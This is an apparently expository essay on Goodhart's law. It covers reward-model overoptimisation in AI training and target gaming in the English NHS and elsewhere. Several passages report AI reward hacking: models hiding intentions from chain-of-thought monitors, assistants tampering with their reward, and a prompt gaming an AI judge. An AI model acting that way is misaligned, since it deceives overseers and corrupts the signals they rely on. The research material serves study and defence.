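Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI training. Their agent divides limited effort among the qualities of an answer. It weighs each quality partly by its real value *w* and partly by the weight *r* that the reward model gives it, where λ is the share of its behavior driven by the score. The ratio of the agent's weight to the real value is λ*r*/*w* + (1 − λ) for a measured quality and 1 − λ for an unmeasured one. If λ is ½ and the reward model gives pleasing the user twice its proper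 weight and accuracy half, the ratio is 1.5 for pleasing the user, 0.75 for accuracy and 0.5 for anything unmeasured.

A developer can often compute *r* directly from the reward model and rank the qualities before deployment, but first has to list the qualities and estimate what each is really worth. Wang and Huang also say that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its ratio exceeds 1. This isn't true in general, because effort is limited and a quality with a ratio of 1.1 can lose effort to one with a ratio of 5.

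They also argue that evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters as agents get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair that interacts adds something to check. This assumes that every interaction needs its own check. A test of the finished program can catch faults in many interactions at once, so coverage may shrink more slowly than they predict.

### Objectives that leave something out

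*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a similar result using a model with no cost of effort. People in the model care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the objective they give a machine includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

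Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has reached its lowest possible value. The proof is that if one were still above its minimum, the machine could get a better score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the score.

One example of the model is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16, and its objective includes only revenue and engagement. As it increases those two, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which total 20, but it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which total 14.1. Pursuing the incomplete objective helps people at first but eventually leaves them worse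 off than when they started.

In that example the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. The second theorem says that the loss can be as large as one likes, and it needs stronger assumptions:

- The objective never changes, and the machine pursues it as far as it can go.
- Every attribute draws on the same limited resources, and lowering an omitted one always frees some.
- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or very bad, so that gains in one attribute can't make up for unlimited losses in another. Steadily diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough for this.
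- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough before reaching its minimum.

The second assumption fails, at least in part, for many real measures. A hospital that gets blood results sooner, for example, may both shorten waits and improve care. The fourth assumption often fails too, since laws, professional habits or complaints may stop an omitted attribute from falling very far. The theorem also describes only where the process ends, not how much optimisation it takes to get there.

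The first assumption is the easiest for a rule-maker to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly update the objective to include the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. The proof requires that the machine not waste resources or change the world faster than people can revise its objective.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues' more recent general account, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, attributes reward hacking to three forces. The first is compression, in which an evaluator reduces many qualities to a single score, so very different behavior can score the same. For instance, a valid proof and a fabricated one can both get full marks if the evaluator checks only the final answer. The second is amplification, in which training searches hard among high-scoring behavior and tends to settle on whatever is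 easiest to produce. The third is co-adaptation, in which developers repair the evaluator, the model adapts to the repair, and the evaluator and the model often end up sharing blind spots.

Compression is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes, and the drift towards behavior that takes less effort resembles the teacher's shift of effort. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, objects that compression alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur. A single number can rank every output correctly, and an evaluator that adds five points to every score is always wrong but does no harm. Wahi also gives an example of amplification without training the model. In a working system, a revised prompt that copied vocabulary that the judge rewarded raised the share of explanations an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding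 defects stayed the same.

The hypothesis makes two predictions that the older models don't. One is that repairing an evaluator often moves or hides the gaming instead of ending it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the teacher's pay rule never changes, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, revisions solve the problem. The evidence for this prediction is mixed. In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read a model's chain of thought caught reward hacking in coding tasks better than monitors that saw only its actions. Once training used the monitor, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. But the survey also cites Wolf and colleagues, who found that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback can slow the decline in quality. The hypothesis should therefore specify when a repair will reduce gaming and when it will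 conceal it, but so far it doesn't.

The other prediction is that gaming spreads from one task to another. Wang and colleagues expect a model that earns reward from one exploit to learn to look for exploits in general, whereas nothing in the multitask model suggests that a teacher who neglects thinking skills will go on to falsify the attendance register. They cite Denison and colleagues, who trained AI assistants on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Learning the easier kinds of gaming made the more serious kinds more likely, and in some cases the assistants tampered with their reward without having been trained to. If gaming spreads, a small exploit in training can lead to more serious ones, while on the older accounts it is only a small loss. The prediction doesn't really follow from compression and amplification, though. One could accept both and still expect each exploit to stay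 within the task where it was learned, so the experiments are better evidence for the spread of gaming than for the hypothesis as a whole.

### Questions to ask before using a measure

1. What does the purpose include that the measure leaves out? For each omission, ask whether it competes with the measured part for time, money or computing power. If it does, it needs a check of its own.
2. How far could the most important omission fall before someone noticed or something else stopped it?
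3. Is the measure wrong about what it does cover? *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) credits Pan and colleagues with separating three such errors: giving things the wrong weights, using a different quantity to capture the same concept (such as speed in place of commuting time), and covering too few cases.
4. How much of the difference between scores is noise? Measure the same actors twice if possible, and look for rare but enormous errors.
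5. Over what range has anyone seen the score and the purpose rise together, and will the target push actors beyond it?
6. If someone raised the score directly, would the purpose benefit, or do the two merely share a cause?
7. What is the cheapest way to raise the score? Give a colleague a day to do it without serving the purpose. With an AI system, run a short period of training and read the highest-scoring outputs.
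8. Can the actor reach whatever produces the score, such as the clock, the records or the test files?
9. What will the actor probably do after the most obvious repair, and who will check for it?
10. How strong does the reward need to be? If the measure omits something essential that competes with what it covers, the best reward may be none.

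## Estimating how much optimisation a measure can bear

When a developer uses a reward model to score two answers from a language model and keeps the higher-scoring one, that will usually be the better answer, because most score differences between ordinary answers reflect real differences in quality. But the top score among a million answers probably belongs to one that the reward model has badly overrated. The same measure can therefore improve results under light optimisation pressure (how hard and how far an actor searches for higher values) and worsen them under heavy pressure. AI researchers call the harmful stage overoptimisation and have tried to work out where it begins.

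### Distance from the starting policy

Their usual measure of optimisation pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which works as a distance between the policy before and after optimisation. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. If nothing has changed, it is 0. If a model used to open half its answers with a greeting and now opens all of them with one, but is otherwise unchanged, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

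Picking the best of *n* answers also counts as a change of policy, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This bound is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly as *n* increases.

### The curves of 2022

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller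 model and recorded the large model's scores for the resulting answers.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average true reward to 0. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-*n* selection: true reward = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: true reward = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *a* reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and *b* how quickly that benefit shrinks. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

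Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 for best-of-*n* selection. These values are only for illustration.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The first ten answers provide more than 70% of the available gain, and a developer would have to sample far beyond the peak to lose it all. Reinforcement learning is easier to overdo. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. With reinforcement learning, true reward returns to zero when *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever *a* and *b* are.

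Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, so they could bear more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A common precaution, subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the score, did not improve the true reward at a given distance. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping sooner would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-*n* selection for a similar effect.

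The experiments used a model as the judge, so they could not include cases where people approve of bad answers. A developer who relied on these curves alone would probably overestimate how much optimisation is safe.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* curve, had a similar error. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general rise and fall.

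*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover as optimisation increases. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. The gain in true reward can be no more than

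σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. A trainer should therefore let *K* grow only with the logarithm of *pM*, because going further adds risk without raising the ceiling. Data also buys less than one might hope. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

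To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, although log *M* accounted for nearly as much. The judge was again a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

A budget that suits one task may be far too large for another. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 unseen cases fell from 50% after 15 steps to 33% after 45, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, its accuracy on a set of 320 examples was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and its answers contained more citations and legal jargon. This is one small study, but it gives good reason not to treat a low KL divergence as proof of safety.

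The decline can also be abrupt. Pan and colleagues, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), gave agents of increasing size the same flawed proxy. Larger agents got more proxy reward and less true reward, and the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly from one size to the next. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger language model overoptimised no more than a smaller one, but they compared only two sizes. A measure that appears safe in tests on a small agent may not be safe for a larger one.

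### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on a fitted curve. It applies to any proxy that correlates with the true reward under their base policy of ordinary behavior. Their Theorem 5.1 can be written as

*G*(true) ≥ [*G*(proxy) − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)] / *r*.

- *G*(true) is how much the new policy improves on the base policy in true reward, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy.
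- *G*(proxy) is the same for the proxy, and a trainer can measure it.
- *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy.
- χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. The occupancy measure gives the visit count of each situation and action as a share of the total. To get χ², one divides the new share by the old one, averages this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtracts 1.

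The square root allows for the worst case, in which every change the policy makes worsens the part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't track. The theorem also requires that the new policy never do anything the base policy never does.

Suppose the correlation *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward has improved by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.2)/0.8 = 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse. A trainer can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², and the penalty should be heavier when the correlation is weaker.

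Language-model training usually penalises changes in the choice of action at each step. Over many steps, small changes can add up and lead to very different situations. In one simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that was only slightly more likely to give a little less insulin each time left patients with glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the situations reached would catch this. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum improvement.

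They prefer χ² to KL divergence because it gives more weight to behaviour that was rare under the base policy. If the new policy does something a hundred times as often as the base policy did, KL divergence weights it by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, while χ² weights it by roughly 100.

This table shows the median true reward in four simulations, with χ² used for both kinds of penalty. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

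| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in all four tests. In the glucose simulation, it achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a ninth. In a fifth test, on a language model, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because each answer counts as a single choice. The true reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training with no penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty.

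These figures overstate how well every kind of penalty would work in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A trainer who can't see the true reward can't choose that way. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that in many of its small grid worlds, no strength of occupancy penalty ranked a good policy above both the cautious starting policy and the one that gamed the reward. The penalty discourages going anywhere new, which a good policy may also need to do.

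*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, tightens the guarantee. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as it can under the worst of them. With both rewards in standard deviations, their bound is

*G*(true) ≥ *r* × *G*(proxy) − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *G*(proxy)²).

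Because of the term subtracted from χ², the policy isn't penalised for the divergence that the proxy improvement required. In the earlier example with χ² at 1.44, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.35 to 0.40. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method in all their test environments, and results that changed less as the correlation varied. They still have to assume a value for *r*, and no such bound can cover situations that the base policy never reaches, where the true reward could be anything.

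### Stopping before the decline

Another approach is to leave the proxy reward unchanged and stop training before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to decide when to stop. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, so all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, and if this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, both rewards increase at first.

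Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't continue straight ahead. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward, and this may lower the true reward. The policy turns again at each new face, and the proxy reward rises more slowly after each turn. A slowdown is therefore a warning sign that the remaining gains may be working against the measure's purpose.

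This gives a stopping rule. If the trainer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. For an angle of 30 degrees, that means stopping when the rate falls below half its maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule must allow for the worst true reward within the angle, so it often stops while the actual reward is still rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

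### When a few errors are enormous

One result on the KL penalty seems to point the other way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. It proves that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while being no more useful than that policy.

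Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an answer that the reward model overrates by at least 1,000 points. A new policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points on average for a KL divergence of about 0.08. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten-billion chance of an error of at least 100,000 points. Producing those answers once in 10,000 times gains the same 10 points for a KL divergence of about 0.001. Larger errors therefore allow the same gain with a smaller KL divergence and fewer overrated answers, while nearly all answers remain as good as before.

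Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on occupancy measures has the same weakness. A χ² penalty works better in this example, because χ² is about 100 in both cases.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They searched one of the models for inputs with extreme scores, and using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 points. But light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are also independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between the two probably explains the decline in the 2022 experiments.

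The stopping rule and the heavy-tail result are consistent, because the stopping rule assumes knowledge that the KL penalty doesn't use. An enormous error in one rare situation would turn the proxy's direction almost 90 degrees from the true reward's. If the trainer knew this and set θ accordingly, the rule would stop training almost at once, but without that knowledge neither method would offer any protection.

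### When nobody can measure the true reward

All of these guarantees need some information about the error, whether it is a correlation, an angle or the shape of a tail. A trainer who has none cannot calculate how much optimisation is safe, and the only policy they know to be acceptable is the one they started with. More often, the true reward can be measured, but is too expensive to measure routinely. Expert judgments on a sample of ordinary outputs can then give a rough value for *r* or θ, and it makes sense to assume a worse value than the estimate.

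A trainer who can't get even that can still take some precautions:

- Stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance has clearly slowed, even if the score is still rising.
- Look at the highest scores among many outputs of the starting policy. A few extreme ones suggest a heavy tail.
- Cap the score. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe, though it can also hide real stakes. A trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss over a merely large one.
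- Collect new comparisons during training. If the 2022 curve holds afresh after each update, dividing the same total distance into *k* rounds adds *b* × *d* × log *k* to the true reward. That assumption can't hold for very many rounds.
- Use a less capable system. In the theoretical model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless people specify its proxy in astronomical detail, but a sufficiently limited agent can use a much rougher proxy to improve on the status quo.

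These measures reduce the risk by an unknown amount, and their success can't be confirmed without some way of observing the true reward.

### Whether this carries over to institutions

None of these experiments involved people working under a target, so their numbers don't carry over to such people, though the general pattern probably does in some cases. Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams, which usually reflect what students know until the incentives are strong enough to make cheating worthwhile. Similarly, a hospital under mild pressure to meet a waiting-time target might speed up its blood tests, and hold ambulances outside only when the pressure increased and the honest improvements had run out.

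Institutions differ from AI training in two important ways. A developer can return to a copy of a model saved earlier in training, but a health ministry can't restore its managers to how they were before they learned to game the target. Optimisation pressure in an institution can also grow while the rule stays the same, as people discover tricks and teach them to each other, so a bonus that was harmless in its first year may be harmful by its fifth.

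Some of the precautions still make sense for institutions. A ministry can raise the stakes in small steps and stop when a step brings less improvement than the one before. It can cap the bonus for any single result, so that one false record can't earn a large payment. It can also track where patients end up, not just what staff do, since a hospital could follow every procedure correctly and still leave patients waiting in ambulances outside.

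## How public bodies and firms game targets

In 2001 the government began giving each National Health Service (NHS) organisation, or trust, in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars, starting with hospitals and soon adding ambulance services. The ratings depended mainly on targets for waiting times. They sharply increased the pressure on hospitals, which the NHS had tended to bail out with extra money when their waiting lists were long. In the first year, the health secretary called the twelve zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). The ratings ended in 2005. Scotland and Wales never adopted them, so researchers can compare what happened with and without them.

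### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe three kinds of gaming that were common in Soviet industry and look for them in the NHS.

A ratchet effect occurs when next year's target is based on this year's result. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tonnes and could produce 125. If it produces 125, its manager gets this year's bonus, but next year's target becomes 125 and any mishap will make him miss it. If it produces 105, he gets the same bonus and an easy target next year. A manager who expects to keep his job will therefore hold back. Bevan and Hood quote the Soviet advice to fulfil the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They also cite research that found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

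England's target for hospital admission largely avoided this problem. The government announced in 2000 that the longest permitted wait would fall in steps from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics, calls this a ratcheting effect too, but the limit was the same for every hospital, so a hospital that did well didn't make its own target harder.

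A threshold effect occurs when a target separates only passes from failures. If the limit on waiting times is nine months, a hospital gains nothing by admitting a patient after three months instead of eight, but it gains a lot by admitting someone after eight months instead of ten. Managers therefore concentrate on cases near the limit. Hospitals that miss the target improve, while those that comfortably meet it can let their performance slip.

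The ambulance figures fit this pattern. The target was for trusts to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin report that the lowest result among trusts rose from 42% in 2000–01 to 68% four years later, while the highest rose only from 87% to 88%, though the best trusts may have had little room to improve. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time, leaving rural patients to wait longer.

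The obvious remedy for each of these two effects causes the other. A single target for everyone removes the ratchet effect but gives the best performers no reason to improve. If each actor's target is based on its own past results, the best performers keep working hard, but the ratchet effect comes back.

Output distortion means neglecting work that the target leaves out, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher. The eye service at a Bristol hospital had a target for patients' first appointments but none for follow-ups. Cancelling a follow-up freed a doctor to see a new patient, who counted towards the target. The service met its target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years because their follow-up appointments were late or never happened.

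Ambulance services had a looser target for less urgent calls, and it carried less weight in the star ratings. Between 2001–02 and 2003–04, the number of trusts meeting the eight-minute target for urgent calls rose from 13 to 22 out of 31, while the number meeting the looser target fell from 18 to 11. Output distortion would produce this pattern, but the figures don't prove that trusts diverted ambulances from less urgent calls to urgent ones.

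### Choosing the date or the weight

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, job-training centres in the United States received bonuses for meeting standards, one of which was the share of trainees who had a job when they officially left the programme. A centre could delay recording a trainee's departure for up to 90 days after the training ended. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke examined records from a large federal evaluation of the programme. They found that centres tended to record a departure promptly when a trainee had a job and to delay it when the trainee did not.

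Training centres could also game the standard at the end of the accounting year by choosing when to record trainees as leavers. Suppose the standard requires 60% of leavers to have jobs, and 62 of a centre's 100 leavers do. The centre also has ten unemployed trainees who have finished their training. If it records three of them as leavers, its rate is 62/103, or 60.2%, but a fourth would lower it to 59.6%. The centre therefore has an incentive to record three and carry the other seven into next year. A centre with 80 successes out of 100 can record all ten and still meet the standard, so none of them count against it next year. Courty and Marschke found that centres did time departures to increase their awards, and concluded that this also made the training less effective.

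Japanese carmakers could get an easier fuel-economy target by making a car heavier. Japan's rules required fewer kilometres per litre from heavier cars, and the requirement fell in steps. If a car was just below a weight threshold, adding a few kilograms could qualify it for the easier standard, which might cost less than improving its engine.

Japan's fuel-economy rules set looser targets for heavier cars, and the targets changed in steps at certain weights. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined cars sold there between 2001 and 2013. They found large clusters of models just above the weights where the targets loosened, compared with the smooth distribution they would expect without the steps. When the government changed the steps, the clusters moved too. They estimated that the rules had led carmakers to add an average of about 110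 kilograms to about 10% of vehicles. The added weight worked against the purpose of the rules because heavier cars burn more fuel, and it also made the cars more dangerous to others in a crash.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

The ambulance target was meant to save lives, especially after cardiac arrest. Officials said that meeting it could save as many as 1,800 people under 75 each year. It applied to category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening. The target had existed since 1996, but few trusts met it until it began to count towards their star ratings in 2002. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars. Only 3 of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01, compared with 26 of 31 in 2004–05.

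For each ambulance call, someone had to record when the clock started and stopped and which category the call belonged to. Officially, the clock started once the control room had established the details of the call and stopped when help arrived, but trusts recorded these times in different ways. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS regulator, found that staff at one service had changed times of more than eight minutes to less than eight, mainly because they felt under pressure to record the "right" answer. When the inspectors re-examined data from every English ambulance service, they found signs of such "corrections" in about a third of trusts. In the clearest case, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and dropped immediately after.

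This was widespread, but it explains only part of the improvement. The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections had raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, while some trusts had improved by up to 20% since 1999.

That estimate doesn't account for how trusts categorised calls. Each trust decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share of emergency calls placed there ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Suppose a trust has 300 category A calls and reaches 195 of them in time, or 65%. If it later moves 40 of the late calls to a lower category, its result becomes 195 out of 260, or 75%, without any ambulance arriving sooner. Staff at many trusts alleged that this kind of reclassification happened, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

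The misreporting continued after the inspection. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that 6 of 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category after the job was over. In Wiltshire, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had named that service among the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

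Auditors found similar problems with hospital waiting lists. Bevan and Hood cite a 2001 report on nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the changes came from junior staff following incorrect procedures, while others looked deliberate. In spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, the Audit Commission found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody checked the figures systematically, although the government was using many of them to judge the trusts that supplied them. Bevan and Hood call this gap the "audit hole" and raise the possibility that ministers preferred not to look.

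### Four situations behind a met target

With so few checks, someone who knew only that a trust had met its target could not tell what lay behind the result. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, distinguish four situations that look the same in the reported figures:

1. All is well, including the work that nobody measures.
2. The measured work is good, but only because the trust has badly neglected other work, as the Bristol eye service did.
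3. The trust has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose. A target that patients should be able to see a family doctor within two working days led many practices to refuse bookings further ahead. In one survey, 30% of patients said their practice did not let them book three or more working days in advance.
4. The trust has missed the target and hidden this with ambiguous or false records, like the ambulance services that altered their times.

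A trust can be in more than one of these situations at once. Some of the figures also reflected real improvements. The London Ambulance Service raised its eight-minute result from 40% to 75.1% after what Wales's public auditor described as sound planning and strong management. In Essex, new managers improved staffing and bought new emergency vehicles.

People's motives also affect which situation a trust ends up in. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest triers", who neither advertise their failures nor falsify their results, from "reactive gamers", who share the government's goals but will cheat if they have a reason and an opportunity. A few organisations volunteer their failures. St George's, a London trust, twice reported bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations itself. Honest managers may begin to copy gamers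 if they see them rewarded. Bevan and Hood had too little evidence to say how many trusts belonged to each group.

### Whether waiting times really fell

The case for targets is still strong. In March 1998, about 67,000 patients in England had been waiting more than a year for hospital admission. By March 2005, the reported number was 24. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on waiting lists in England had reportedly waited more than a year, compared with 10% of those on the lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

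*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared waiting times in England and Scotland using quarterly data from 1997–98 to 2003–04. The two countries had similar health policies until 1999, when the British government handed control of Scotland's health services to a new Scottish administration. Scotland also had a maximum wait, but it did not publish waiting times for each hospital or dismiss managers whose hospitals exceeded the limit.

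The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England. If the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by ten percentage points in England and four in Scotland, the estimated effect would be a fall of six points. This removes any influence that affected both countries equally, but it assumes that waits would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the English policy.

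Propper and colleagues estimate that the policy reduced the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20%, and the number waiting more than a year by about 60%. The results differed between published and unpublished data, but waits fell relative to Scotland in both. England's limit was longer than six months throughout the study, so the drop in waits of more than six months suggests that hospitals did more than move patients from just above the limit to just below it. However, hospitals may have been preparing for the six-month limit that the government had already announced for 2005.

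Wales set its ambulance service the same eight-minute target as England but without the star ratings, and between 2001 and 2004 the service reached only about half of category A calls in time. The Welsh government responded by lowering the target to 65% of calls and then to 60%. *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, an account of Bevan's research by his own university, LSE, cites a later report that waiting times also fell in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland once their governments adopted targets for them. This makes it less likely that something peculiar to England caused the original improvement.

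In 2009 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published two answers to the question *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* Bevan (2009) answered no. He called the target regime "the worst system ever invented, except for all the others", adapting Churchill's remark about democracy. He argued that gaming shows people are taking a target seriously, and that the right response is to audit the results and make random checks. He also argued that faster treatment is itself good for patients, such as those with cancer. Bevan had a stake in the system because he had helped to develop the star ratings at the Commission for Health Improvement.

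The comparisons don't show which part of the policy worked. England introduced demanding targets, published ratings and threatened managers' jobs at about the same time, and Propper and colleagues say they did not test the effect of targets alone. Bevan and Hamblin think the fear of public shame was especially important. They cite an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Hospitals whose results appeared in a public report made greater efforts to improve than those that received a private report or none.

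Money may also have helped, since there is some evidence that health spending rose faster in England than in Scotland. Propper and colleagues tried to allow for this. Bevan replies that England still spent the least per person of the four countries, but a sudden increase could have paid for many of the extra operations even so.

False records are less likely to explain the whole fall. The auditors found thousands of altered records, but the number of year-long waits in the figures fell by tens of thousands. The Audit Commission later checked 55 trusts and concluded that the reporting errors did not undermine the national trends.

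The effect on work outside the targets is harder to know. Propper and colleagues say their data could not reveal unintended consequences. According to OHE (2016), a follow-up study found that the quality of care, as measured by deaths and hospital readmissions, had not suffered. This is reassuring about the most serious harms, but neither measure would have detected the harm to the Bristol patients who lost their sight.

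### What the critics argue

Gubb (2009), of the think tank Civitas, gave the other answer in the BMJ. He argued that the most stubborn problems in health care are poor communication, leadership and teamwork, and that targets had made them worse. In his view, if managers treat staff as selfish or passive, staff will start to behave that way. He preferred Toyota's approach of redesigning the whole process of work, and pointed to an Australian hospital that had adopted it.

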